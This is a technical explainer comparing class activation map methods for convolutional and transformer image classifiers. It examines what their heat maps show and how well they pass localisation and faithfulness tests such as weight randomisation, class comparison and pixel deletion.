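**Grad-CAM++** is meant to highlight every instance of an object, or the whole of it. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why Grad-CAM can fail to do this, using three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which a pattern fills 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 where the pattern appears and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern almost vanishes from the map. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and weights the rest so that all three patterns appear equally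 bright. However, the gradients in this example can't occur on a layer that feeds global average pooling, because there the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) also found weak points in the derivation and concluded that the method gives very nearly the same result as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

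**LayerCAM** gets finer detail from earlier layers, which have more cells. Gradients in these layers vary too much across the image for one weight per channel to work well. LayerCAM therefore multiplies each value by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero. This removes evidence against the class before the channels are combined, so the map's cells don't add up to the score.

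**Score-CAM** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels by testing masked images instead of using gradients. It enlarges a channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it. The channel's weight depends on the class score for this masked image minus the score for a baseline image. The paper's algorithm then applies softmax across the channels, which makes every weight positive, even for a channel whose masked image scores below the baseline.

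The Score-CAM paper's case against gradients includes an image where the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, raised the class score less than channels with weights of 0.027 and 0.021. This doesn't necessarily show an error in Grad-CAM, because its weights measure the effect per unit of a channel's value, so a channel with a high weight and low values can contribute little. Score-CAM is slow because it runs the network once per channel, so doubling a network's width doubles the number of runs. In Cai's tests with ResNet-50, Score-CAM took over 32 hours to process ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

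**Ablation-CAM** measures how much the class score falls when a channel is removed. According to *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025), it replaces a feature map with zeros or with its average and uses the change in score as the weight. In B0 only zeros would work, because replacing a map with its average leaves the pooled value unchanged. Setting a channel to zero in B0 lowers the score by the channel's weight times its average, so Ablation-CAM gives extra weight to channels that respond over a wide area. For example, the two channels from the discussion of average pooling, (4, 0, 0, 0) with a weight of 1 and (4, 4, 4, 4) with a weight of 0.25, each add 1 to the score, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of 1. The resulting map is (8, 4, 4, 4), in which the peak stands out much less than in CAM's (5, 1, 1, 1).

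**Eigen-CAM** shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) compute the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the combination of channels that captures the most variation. They count it as an advantage that mistakes in the fully connected layers don't affect the map. But because the method ignores those layers, every class gets the same map, and the map can't show why the network chose a label. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues confirmed that the map barely changes when they replace the classifier's final weights with random ones.

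**Finer-CAM** is for telling similar classes apart. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, found that the two classes' maps for a photograph of a grosbeak were nearly identical, because the blue body raises both scores. They subtract a share γ of the similar class's score before computing the gradients, so that each channel's weight becomes

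αₖ(grosbeak) − γ × αₖ(grandala)

With γ = 0 this is Grad-CAM. By default, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes. Oh and Noh's ambiguity is a shift in the weights of all classes that leaves the probabilities unchanged. It cancels completely only at γ = 1. At 0.6, 40% of the shift remains in the map, a drawback that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss.

**ShapleyCAM** is meant to share the class score fairly among the cells. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each player with the average amount they add to a team's result, over all the orders in which the players could join. Cai treats the cells as players. An exact calculation for 49 cells would need 2⁴⁹ combinations, so Cai approximates the score from its gradients. With gradients alone, each cell's Shapley value is its HiResCAM value. ShapleyCAM adds a correction from second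 derivatives, which describe how the gradients change, and then averages over the cells as Grad-CAM does. On B0's last layer, the class score is linear, so the correction is zero. Cai's maps still differ from CAM there because Cai explains the class score plus the logarithm of the probability, which also depends on the other classes.

The methods are easiest to compare on B0's last grid, where their formulas simplify. In the table, wₖ is the class's weight for channel k, aₖ is the average of that channel's feature map, and vₖ is one similar class's weight for the same channel. The table omits factors that are the same for all channels because normalisation removes them.

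| Method | Weight of channel k on B0's last grid |
|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | wₖ |
| LayerCAM | wₖ if positive, otherwise 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | wₖ / (2 + wₖaₖ) if wₖ is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Ablation-CAM | wₖaₖ |
| Finer-CAM | wₖ − 0.6vₖ |
| ShapleyCAM | wₖ, adjusted for the weights of the other classes |
| Score-CAM | from the score of a masked image |
| Eigen-CAM | from the feature maps alone |

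In the row for Grad-CAM++, the term wₖaₖ is one channel's contribution to the score. With 1,280 channels, most contributions are small compared with 2, so Grad-CAM++ comes very close to simply dropping negative weights.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each token using information from all the others. In the ViT-B/16 that Chapagai and colleagues trained alongside their DenseNet, a 320-pixel image gives 400 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. The attention layers also combine information from the patches into an extra class token, and a linear layer computes the scores from that token alone.

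To apply Grad-CAM, Chapagai and colleagues arranged the 400 patch tokens in a 20 × 20 grid and treated each token's 768 numbers as channels. They used the tokens from just before the last attention layer, because after that layer the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token and their gradients are zero. The gradients before that layer pass through the attention step and vary between patches, so the equality with CAM no longer holds, and the resulting maps were spread almost evenly over the image. Some transformers, such as Swin, average their patch tokens before the linear layer, so the equality holds again at their last layer.

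Eshghi and colleagues list alternatives made for transformers, including maps of the attention from the class token to each patch. Such a map shows where the class token drew information from, and it is the same for every class. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, uses a written phrase in place of the class, so a map for that phrase also depends on its wording.

### What the label "CAM" leaves open

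Maps labelled "CAM", or even "Grad-CAM", can show different quantities in different papers. Chapagai and colleagues differentiate the class score, so their map for a finding shows the support for that finding alone. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues differentiate the softmax probability when they compare methods on a network that sorts brain scans into three tumour types and healthy tissue. By Cai's formula, their Grad-CAM map for one tumour type shows where the evidence favours it over the other three classes. Tissue that looks equally like all three tumours could be bright on a map made from the class score and much dimmer on one made from the softmax probability, even for the same network and scan.

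## What does a bright region mean?

Suppose EfficientNet-B0 labels a photograph "duck" and the class activation map is bright over the bird's head. A reader might take the bright region as support for any of five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The cell over the head added a lot to the "duck" score | The map's values before rescaling |
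| The pixels beneath the cell caused its high value | A change in the cell's value when those pixels change |
| The network needs those pixels | A lower score or a different label without them |
| The duck is there | A box or mask that a person has drawn around the duck |
| The network attends to the duck, or understands what a duck is | Reliance on the duck's pixels, and correct labels for ducks in unfamiliar settings |

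The map guarantees only the first claim, because the class score is the average of the map's values plus a constant. This would hold even for a network with random weights. But the guarantee applies only to the raw values, since normalisation hides how much a bright cell added to the score.

### Why a cell is not a patch of the image

Each cell in B0's heat map has a receptive field that covers the whole photograph, although enlarging the map makes the cell's value appear to come only from the 32 × 32 pixels beneath it.

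Receptive fields overlap heavily even in networks where cells map to pixels much more simply. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) describes a network without padding, the border of extra values that most networks add around their feature maps, so each cell corresponds to one exact square of the image. With a receptive field of 200 pixels and steps of 8 pixels, a 224-pixel image gives a 4 × 4 grid. A heat map would draw two opposite corner cells in opposite corners of the photograph, but their squares are offset by only 24 pixels in each direction and share 176 × 176 of their 200 × 200 pixels, or 77%.

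EfficientNet's squeeze-and-excitation steps also link distant regions by rescaling whole channels. Suppose one channel responds to ducks' heads and has a value of 10 in the cell over the head. A lake around the duck might lead the network to multiply this channel by 0.9, which would make the value 9. A lawn might lead it to multiply the channel by 0.5, which would make the value 5. The bright spot would be over the head in both photographs, but the lake would account for 4 of the 9 units in the first.

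There are still reasons to expect a rough match between cells and the pixels beneath them. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that when an object moves across the image, the responses to it move across the grid in the same direction. Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field also influence it more than distant ones. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) uses this second fact to enlarge maps by spreading each cell's value over the surrounding pixels along a bell curve, so distant cells can also contribute to a pixel's brightness. This is closer to how the network works than ordinary interpolation, but a single bell curve can't describe cells that depend on areas of different shapes.

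Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, found such differences. They chose one cell, changed the image in up to 500 small steps to push the cell's values towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended mainly on the head or an ear. Others depended on broad areas of the body and background, although this network has no squeeze-and-excitation steps. In a fairly shallow face-recognition network, cells depended mostly on the pixels near their own position. In deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. These results disprove a strict match between cells and patches. However, Zhang and Günther show only a few images and don't measure how often mismatches happen or how large the typical error is.

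Training a classifier doesn't force each cell to describe its own part of the image either. The classifier learns from one label for the whole image, so a cell can carry information about distant parts of the scene without penalty. Mucsányi and colleagues contrast this with networks that learn from a label for every pixel, where each cell has to describe its own surroundings.

Some methods can highlight parts of an image that the network can't use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the methods they tested can still assign positive values there. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can cause this error, but not on B0's last grid, where averaging changes nothing.

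A researcher can show that the pixels beneath a bright cell caused its value only by changing them and measuring the cell again. Showing that the network's choice of class depends on those pixels requires checking whether the choice changes too. Suppose the "duck" score is 8, the next-highest score is 5, and covering the head lowers the "duck" score to 6. The head's pixels contributed to the score, but the network would still have chosen "duck" without them.

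### Why the map for one class is incomplete

Oh and Noh showed, by shifting one channel's weights, that the maps can change while the probabilities stay the same. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove more generally that adding any single map to the maps of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every class score changes by the same amount and the differences between scores stay the same.

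The table applies this to the 2 × 2 example, in which the network gave class B a higher probability (62%) than class A.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for class A | 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Map for class B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B minus A | −4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Map added to both classes | −3 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| New map for A | 4 | 8 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
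| New map for B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| New B minus new A | −4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Class B's map originally peaked in the top left cell, and now only the top right cell is bright. The probability is still 62%, and the difference map, which shows why the classifier made its decision, hasn't changed either. The top left cell favoured A, and the other three together favoured B slightly more.

The example's two channels couldn't produce the added map, because each has equal values in the last three cells. But B0 has 1,280 channels and 49 cells, so some combination of its feature maps can usually produce almost any pattern on a single image.

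The differences also determine the probabilities. For a network without a bias, Setpal and Liu's formula becomes, with average pooling,

p꜀ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−D꜀ⱼ)

where D꜀ⱼ is the average of class c's map minus class j's map, and the sum runs over all classes, including c itself. For class B in the example, this is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62.

Setpal and Liu add that if all the differences are zero at some position, that region of the image doesn't influence the prediction. This is true of the cell, but the pixels beneath it can still influence the prediction through other cells.

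Ordinary training probably keeps large shifts of this kind rare. For each training image, the gradients of the usual loss with respect to the class scores sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a channel's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, gradually removes any shift in the random starting weights. Optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight follow this pattern only approximately. If each channel's weights sum to zero over the classes, the average of all the classes' maps is zero in every cell, so subtracting that average from one class's map changes nothing.

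Even then, the average class may be the wrong comparison. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the blue body would probably stay bright, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes aren't blue birds. Subtracting the map for a similar blue bird, as Finer-CAM does in part, would isolate the wings better. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) offers both kinds of comparison. One version subtracts the mean of the other classes' scores before computing gradients. Another subtracts the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which gives the most weight to the highest-scoring one. This second difference is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen class, so the map explains the network's odds for that class.

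The subtraction has to come before normalisation because, as *CAPE* (2024) notes, normalised maps are not comparable across classes. In the example, min-max normalisation turned both original maps into (1, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting one normalised map from the other would give zero everywhere and suggest that no cell favoured either class.

A difference map also doesn't show how much a cell supports each class. A value of 2 could come from 1 and −1, where the cell supports one class and counts against the other, or from 101 and 99, where it strongly supports both. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly point out that the difference map for two bird species doesn't show, without the individual maps, whether a wing counted for both. A reader needs both classes' maps and their difference, all on the same scale.

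### Does the bright region show where the object is?

Zhou and colleagues used their maps to find objects with a network trained only on image labels, a task called weakly supervised object localisation. Their best-known result is a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% on ImageNet's test set, which means that for 37.1% of images, none of five guesses had both the right label and an accurate enough box. A fully supervised AlexNet, trained on boxes as well as labels, had an error of 34.2%.

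The two figures are close partly because the networks differ. Zhou and colleagues used an altered GoogLeNet, which classifies images better than AlexNet, and better labels also reduce this error. GoogLeNet with full supervision had an error of 26.7%, more than 10 points below the 37.1%. The 37.1% also depended on a rule that took two boxes from the map of the most likely class, two from the second and one from the third. With a single box for each of the five most likely classes, the error was 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues adopted the rule because it had helped on the validation images, so they did use some information about true boxes.

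Later researchers tried to make the maps cover the whole object instead of only its most distinctive part. Hide-and-Seek, for example, hides random patches of the training images so that the network has to use other parts of the object. Other methods erase the brightest region during training. Reported top-1 localisation accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. But researchers tuned their methods with different amounts of bounding-box information, and some chose settings by checking results on the test images.

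In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on equal terms, testing CAM and five later methods with three networks on three datasets. They tuned every method on the same small set of images with known object locations, tried 30 random combinations of settings for each, and used the brightness threshold that suited it best. The baselines were a blurred blob at the centre of every image and a network trained directly on the tuning images. They then repeated the study with stricter measures in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020). The table shows scores averaged over all the networks and datasets, where higher is better.

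| Method | First study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Best later method on average | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Blob at the image centre | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Network trained on the tuning images | 75.7 | 72.3 |

The later methods had brought almost no improvement. Choe and colleagues attribute part of the earlier gains to the choice of threshold. In their example, CAM's map of a duck has a sharp peak on the face, while two later methods spread the brightness over the body. The wider maps can give better boxes at one fixed threshold, but the boxes are about equally good when each method uses its own best threshold. The blob's score is also a reason for caution. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map can score above 50 without any information from the network or the image.

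Better classification didn't reliably mean better localisation either. With VGG on the bird photographs in the extended study, Hide-and-Seek had a classification accuracy of 75.9%, against 50.1% for CAM, but a lower localisation score, at 71.2 against 75.4.

Localisation has improved since then, mostly by separating it from classification. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) reports a suitable box for 77.9% of ImageNet images when the method is given the correct class. The previous best result in its comparison was 75.0%, and CAM on VGG-16 reached 59.0%. Careful tuning narrows the gap to CAM, since Choe and colleagues got 61.1% to 65.3% from CAM at the same required overlap.

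TriLite uses a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images and keeps its weights fixed. A small module divides the image into foreground, background and ambiguous regions, while a separate linear layer predicts the class from the transformer's class token. The maps can therefore locate the object well without showing how that layer predicts the class. Much of the gain comes from the transformer's training. The same module reached 71.7% with a transformer of similar size trained on ImageNet's labels.

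### Does the network attend to the object or understand it?

B0 has no attention layers like a transformer's, so "the network attends to the duck" is a loose description. It could mean that cells over the duck added to the score, or that the network relies on the duck's pixels. The map supports only the first meaning.

Saying that a network "understands" something is a claim about images it hasn't seen, whereas a map describes only one image. Setpal and Liu give an example with Waterbirds, a dataset in which every training image shows a waterbird by water or a landbird on land. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled 98.7% of new images when the backgrounds matched the birds, but only 41.7% when the backgrounds were swapped, which is worse than guessing between the two classes.

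The accuracy on the swapped backgrounds shows that the network's recognition of the birds depended on the setting. Someone looking at the maps could easily have missed this, because on average 54% of a map's total absolute value lay on the bird and 46% on the background.

### Localisation and faithfulness

Localisation is how well a map agrees with a box or mask around the object, while faithfulness is how well it reflects what the network's output depends on. Eshghi and colleagues note that a map can look sharp and still be unfaithful, and that a faithful map can reveal that the network uses an unwanted shortcut.

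Choe and colleagues show why even a perfect classifier may give maps that locate objects badly. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head comes from a duck photograph 95% of the time, a patch of water 60% of the time, and a patch showing webbed feet 40% of the time, because geese have them too. A map of these probabilities is brighter on the water than on the feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold can outline just the whole duck, even though every value in the map is correct.

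Choe and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of water without ducks, which would make water weaker evidence for "duck". This would improve localisation by changing what the classifier learns, but it would not make the map a more accurate account of the original classifier.

If a map is bright on the lake, the network may be using the water, or it may be using the duck and the map is wrong. We can't tell which by comparing the map with a box around the duck, because the map gets the same low localisation score in both cases.

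The same problem affects tests of difference maps. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a test that takes pairs of similar bird species and compares the difference between their class maps with the body parts where the species differ. CAM scored 29.6 on average. One version of CALM, which rebuilds the classifier's last layers so that the map's values are probabilities, scored 34.3. Mucsányi and colleagues caution that the test doesn't measure whether either map is faithful, because the network may tell the species apart by something other than the parts people marked.

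## Do the maps pass tests of faithfulness?

Researchers have no correct answer to compare a map against, because a person can outline an object but not the evidence a network used. On a brain scan, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, that evidence may include swelling outside the tumour. Researchers instead check for properties that a faithful map should have. For example, the map should change when the network's weights change, and hiding the parts of the image it highlights should make the network less confident.

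On EfficientNet-B0's last grid, a class activation map accounts exactly for the class score. Faithfulness tests matter for claims that go further, such as that the network needs the pixels beneath the bright cells, or that the map explains why one class scored higher than another. They also matter for methods and layers without this exact link to the score.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

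In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and computing the map again. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, and it may do little more than trace the edges in the photograph. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) reports that when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights or the training labels, the maps from some methods stayed the same.

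Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the weight test on EfficientNet-B1, the next size up from B0, which they had trained to classify brain scans. They first randomised only the classifier head, the final part, which computes the scores, and then progressively earlier blocks as well. For each of 60 scans, they ranked the positions in the maps from before and after randomisation by brightness and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order hasn't changed, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The table gives averages over five sets of random weights. It includes XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that averages a channel's gradients with more weight on the cells where the channel responds strongly.

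| Method | Head randomised | Down to block 6 | Down to block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM scores 1.000 by definition because it never uses the head. LayerCAM's 0.920 is more surprising, because LayerCAM does use the gradients of the chosen class. Its score is probably this high because it sets negative gradients to zero before combining the channels.

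Suppose 1,280 channels all have the value 2 in a cell over a busy part of the image and 1 in a cell over a dull part, and a random head gives each channel a weight of 1 or −1. If the method keeps all the weights, the positive and negative channels nearly cancel. The busy cell's total is typically within about 70 of zero, and chance decides whether it is higher or lower than the dull cell's. If the method drops the negative weights, about 640 channels remain, so the busy cell totals about 1,280 and the dull cell about 640, whatever the random weights were. The map then mostly shows where the feature maps are strong overall, so changing the head hardly affects it.

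LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in about 31% of the scans, compared with about 20% for Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence that LayerCAM explains the network well, because its map would look almost the same if the network could no longer recognise tumours.

The test is better at exposing bad methods than at ranking the others. When the earlier blocks were also randomised, most of the gradient-based methods had similar values, which varied more between random draws than between methods. A method can also pass without explaining anything. A program that picked new random channel weights every time would pass, because its map would change after randomisation.

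A faithful map need not score zero either. When only the classifier's head changes, the old and new maps are still built from the same feature maps. On a brain scan, most channels probably respond differently to the patient's head than to the black background, so two maps with unrelated weights can still both show the outline of the patient's head. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also ignore the sign of the correlation, so a map with its bright and dark areas exactly swapped would count as unchanged.

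The results for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also show that the test doesn't quite apply to an ordinary class activation map. The two methods give identical maps on the layer just before average pooling. Their results differ here, so if the classifier kept EfficientNet's pooling, the maps must come from an earlier point in the network.

Other researchers judge the test's results by eye. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a network with about 298,000 weights to recognise 38 hand signs. After they randomised the network's head and last stage, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. This rules out maps that only trace edges, but it doesn't show that the original maps marked the right part of the hand.

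### Comparing the maps of two classes

A map can depend on the trained weights and still look the same for every class. Williamson and colleagues tested for this by computing two maps of each photograph, one for the network's most likely class and one for the second most likely. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measured what share of these pixels the two sets had in common. Two random sets of that size would share about 5% of their pixels.

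For each network, Williamson and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images at random and kept those the network classified correctly. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. The table gives the results on ImageNet. CASE is their own method.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation layer |
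|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Williamson and colleagues describe many of the maps as nearly identical across classes, but the test establishes less than that. A method passes only if the data show an overlap below 50%. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the p-value was 1, so the overlap was usually above half, but a p-value doesn't measure how far above. Passing is also weak evidence that the maps differ by class, because two maps that share 45% of their brightest pixels are still far more alike than expected by chance.

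The coarse grid also affects the result. In a 224 × 224 image, 5% of the pixels is about 2,500, or two and a half cells of a 7 × 7 grid. The test therefore mostly checks whether the two maps peak in the same place. Two maps could differ over the rest of the image and still fail.

For DenseNet, the results depend heavily on the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues found that every method passed when applied to the last convolution, but most failed when applied to the normalisation layer that follows it. They attribute the passes to sparse activity in the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels respond to a typical class. But that convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that DenseNet-201 gives the classifier, and the rest come from earlier layers. Maps from those 32 channels may differ between classes because they leave out most of what the classifier uses.

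A map can fail a test and still be faithful. The two most likely classes are often similar, like the grosbeak and the grandala. If their Grad-CAM maps overlap on the layer just before ResNet-50's pooling, the evidence for both classes is in the same place, though the maps don't show why one class scored higher.

CASE addresses that question by removing what a class shares with its competitors. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one, then subtracts the part of the chosen class's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. For example, if the chosen class has weights of 3 and 1 for two channels, and the competitors' average weights are 1 and 1, the shared part is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves weights of 1 and −1. The second channel now counts against the class instead of for it, because it supports the competitors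 relatively more. CASE succeeds in the test partly by design, since it removes the evidence that makes maps overlap.

Cai gives an example that similar evidence can't explain. A photograph shows a boxer dog and a tiger cat, and the chosen class is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid to which ResNet-18 gives the lowest probability of all 1,000 classes. Grad-CAM highlights essentially nothing, but LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ still highlight the animals. Both of these methods drop negative gradients, so nothing cancels the orchid class's positive weights for some channels that respond to animals. This would also explain why their maps changed less than Grad-CAM's when the classifier's head was randomized.

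The problem is most awkward when a user wants to understand a mistake. Ahmed and Syfullah compared the Grad-CAM maps for the correct and predicted signs on five misclassified images, and in all five, both maps fell on the same hand. They conclude that the network looked in the right place and confused similar signs. That may be true, but a method that highlights the hand for any sign would produce the same maps.

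### Networks that can't use part of the image

A researcher can also build a network for which part of the correct answer is known. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this with their VGG-like network, which can't use the lower part of the image. A small example shows how a map can still highlight that part. Suppose a network has one channel on a 2 × 2 grid and connects each cell directly to the class score, with a weight of 4 for each of the two top cells and 0 for each of the two bottom cells.

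| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | |
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The convolutional filters slide over the whole image, so the feature map has high values at the bottom even though the score doesn't depend on them. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by one weight, and its brightest cell is in the bottom half, which can't affect the score. Any method with a single positive weight per channel would have the same problem, including Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. HiResCAM and LayerCAM avoid it because they multiply each value by the gradient in its own cell, which is zero at the bottom.

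The test doesn't require anyone to judge what the network ought to use, but the network is artificial. A classifier with average pooling uses every cell of its grid. The result is therefore a warning about networks like VGG, and about maps from earlier layers, where gradients also vary from cell to cell.

### Removing and restoring pixels

The most common tests change the image and measure the network's response. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from brightest to dimmest on the heat map and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. It then plots the probability against the share of pixels removed and computes the area under the curve. If the probability stays at 1 until half the pixels are gone and then drops to 0, the area is 0.5. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early, which gives a small area.

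The insertion test instead starts with a blurred or empty image and restores the map's brightest pixels first, so a faithful map should give a large area under the score curve. In both tests, removing or restoring pixels in random order gives a control.

Ahmed and Syfullah started the insertion test from a blurred image and ended the deletion test with one. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) repeated the tests on photographs of tree bark, and *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) repeated them on photographs of diseased crops. Each test used 200 images. The ranges in the table cover Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

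| Images | Deletion, random order | Deletion, map order | Insertion, random order | Insertion, map order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | 0.211 | 0.081–0.110 | 0.605 | 0.774–0.888 |
| Tree bark | 0.342 | 0.298–0.306 | 0.354 | 0.454–0.476 |
| Crop disease | 0.225 | 0.340–0.356 | 0.902 | 0.925–0.932 |

On the hand signs, both methods clearly beat the random order. The margin is smaller for bark, as one would expect if the evidence is spread over the whole trunk. On the crop images, the maps appear worse than no map in the deletion test but slightly better in the insertion test.

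Mandal and colleagues explain the crop result by the size of the leaf, which fills most of the frame. Removing one bright region leaves enough of the leaf for the network to recognise the disease, while random deletion damages the texture everywhere. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such images. But they chose between the tests after seeing the results, and the maps could score only slightly higher on insertion than random restoration, which already reaches 0.902.

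More generally, a photograph with blurred patches or missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the change removed evidence for the class, or because the image is strange. The random control doesn't separate these causes, because scattered holes and one large hole make an image strange in different ways.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found the same problem on brain scans. A version of their method that combines several layers to get finer maps had the highest insertion score of the methods they compared, 0.847. Its deletion score was 0.510, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.465. They suggest that deletion guided by a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid region. They also argue that deletion is least trustworthy on medical images, because replacing tissue produces scans unlike any in the training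 data. This is plausible, but it also excuses a poor result for their own method.

The pixel tests and the randomisation test can rank methods differently. On the brain scans, LayerCAM had an insertion score of 0.806, compared with 0.695 for XGrad-CAM. But randomising the head hardly changed LayerCAM's maps, while it changed XGrad-CAM's much more. LayerCAM may score well on insertion because it highlights prominent structures, and restoring those helps the network whichever class the map is meant to explain. Eigen-CAM did badly on both tests, with an insertion score of 0.706.

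Williamson and colleagues found a similar mismatch between methods' results on pixel removal and their ability to tell classes apart. They hid the pixels in the brightest 5% of each map and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet-50, it fell by an average of 0.136 with Grad-CAM and 0.141 with CASE, a difference that chance could easily explain, although only CASE had passed the class test. On VGG-19, it fell by 0.154 with LayerCAM and 0.132 with CASE, although LayerCAM had failed the class test. Pixels that support several classes can strongly affect the probability without explaining why the model chose one of those classes over another.

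### Average drop and its flaw

Average drop needs only one altered image. The program rescales the heat map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so bright regions stay visible and dark ones turn black. If y is the original probability of the class and o is its probability on the masked image, then

average drop = 100 × the mean of max(0, y − o) / y

over all images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%, and a rise counts as zero. A lower figure is supposed to mean a more faithful map. A companion measure, increase in confidence, is the percentage of images whose probability rises after masking.

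Average drop is flawed because a map can score well by hiding almost none of the image. Cai describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gives the same weight to every pixel except one. The masked image is almost identical to the original, so the average drop is close to zero, even though the map contains no information about the network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left average drop out of their evaluation because of published criticism of it.

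Cai also reports the drop after reversing the mask, which removes the bright regions, and here a larger drop is better. Like the first measure, this one can reward a map for covering more of the photograph. A map that is bright everywhere would do well because removing its bright regions leaves a black image.

Cai's comparison on ResNet-18 is consistent with this. When Grad-CAM explained the class score plus the logarithm of the probability, instead of the class score alone, the total brightness of the maps rose from 27.58 to 38.68 on Cai's scale. The average drop fell from 30.20% to 18.71%, and the drop after removing the bright regions rose from 42.20% to 51.90%, both improvements. The new maps may be more faithful, but they would probably have improved on both measures just by being larger.

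One remedy is a score called ADCC, which combines average drop with coherency and a penalty for total brightness. Coherency is high if the masked photograph produces nearly the same heat map as the original. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus the total brightness and one minus the average drop, all as fractions. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, these three terms are 0.971, 0.616 and 0.862, which gives an ADCC of 0.786. A map that is bright everywhere scores close to zero because its second term is close to zero. But ADCC assumes that a smaller map is better, which needn't be true if the network uses the whole leaf or trunk.

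Cai concludes that agreement with human logic is still a more reliable guide than these measures. But a faithful map of a network that relies on the background would score poorly by that standard.

### Random channel weights as a baseline

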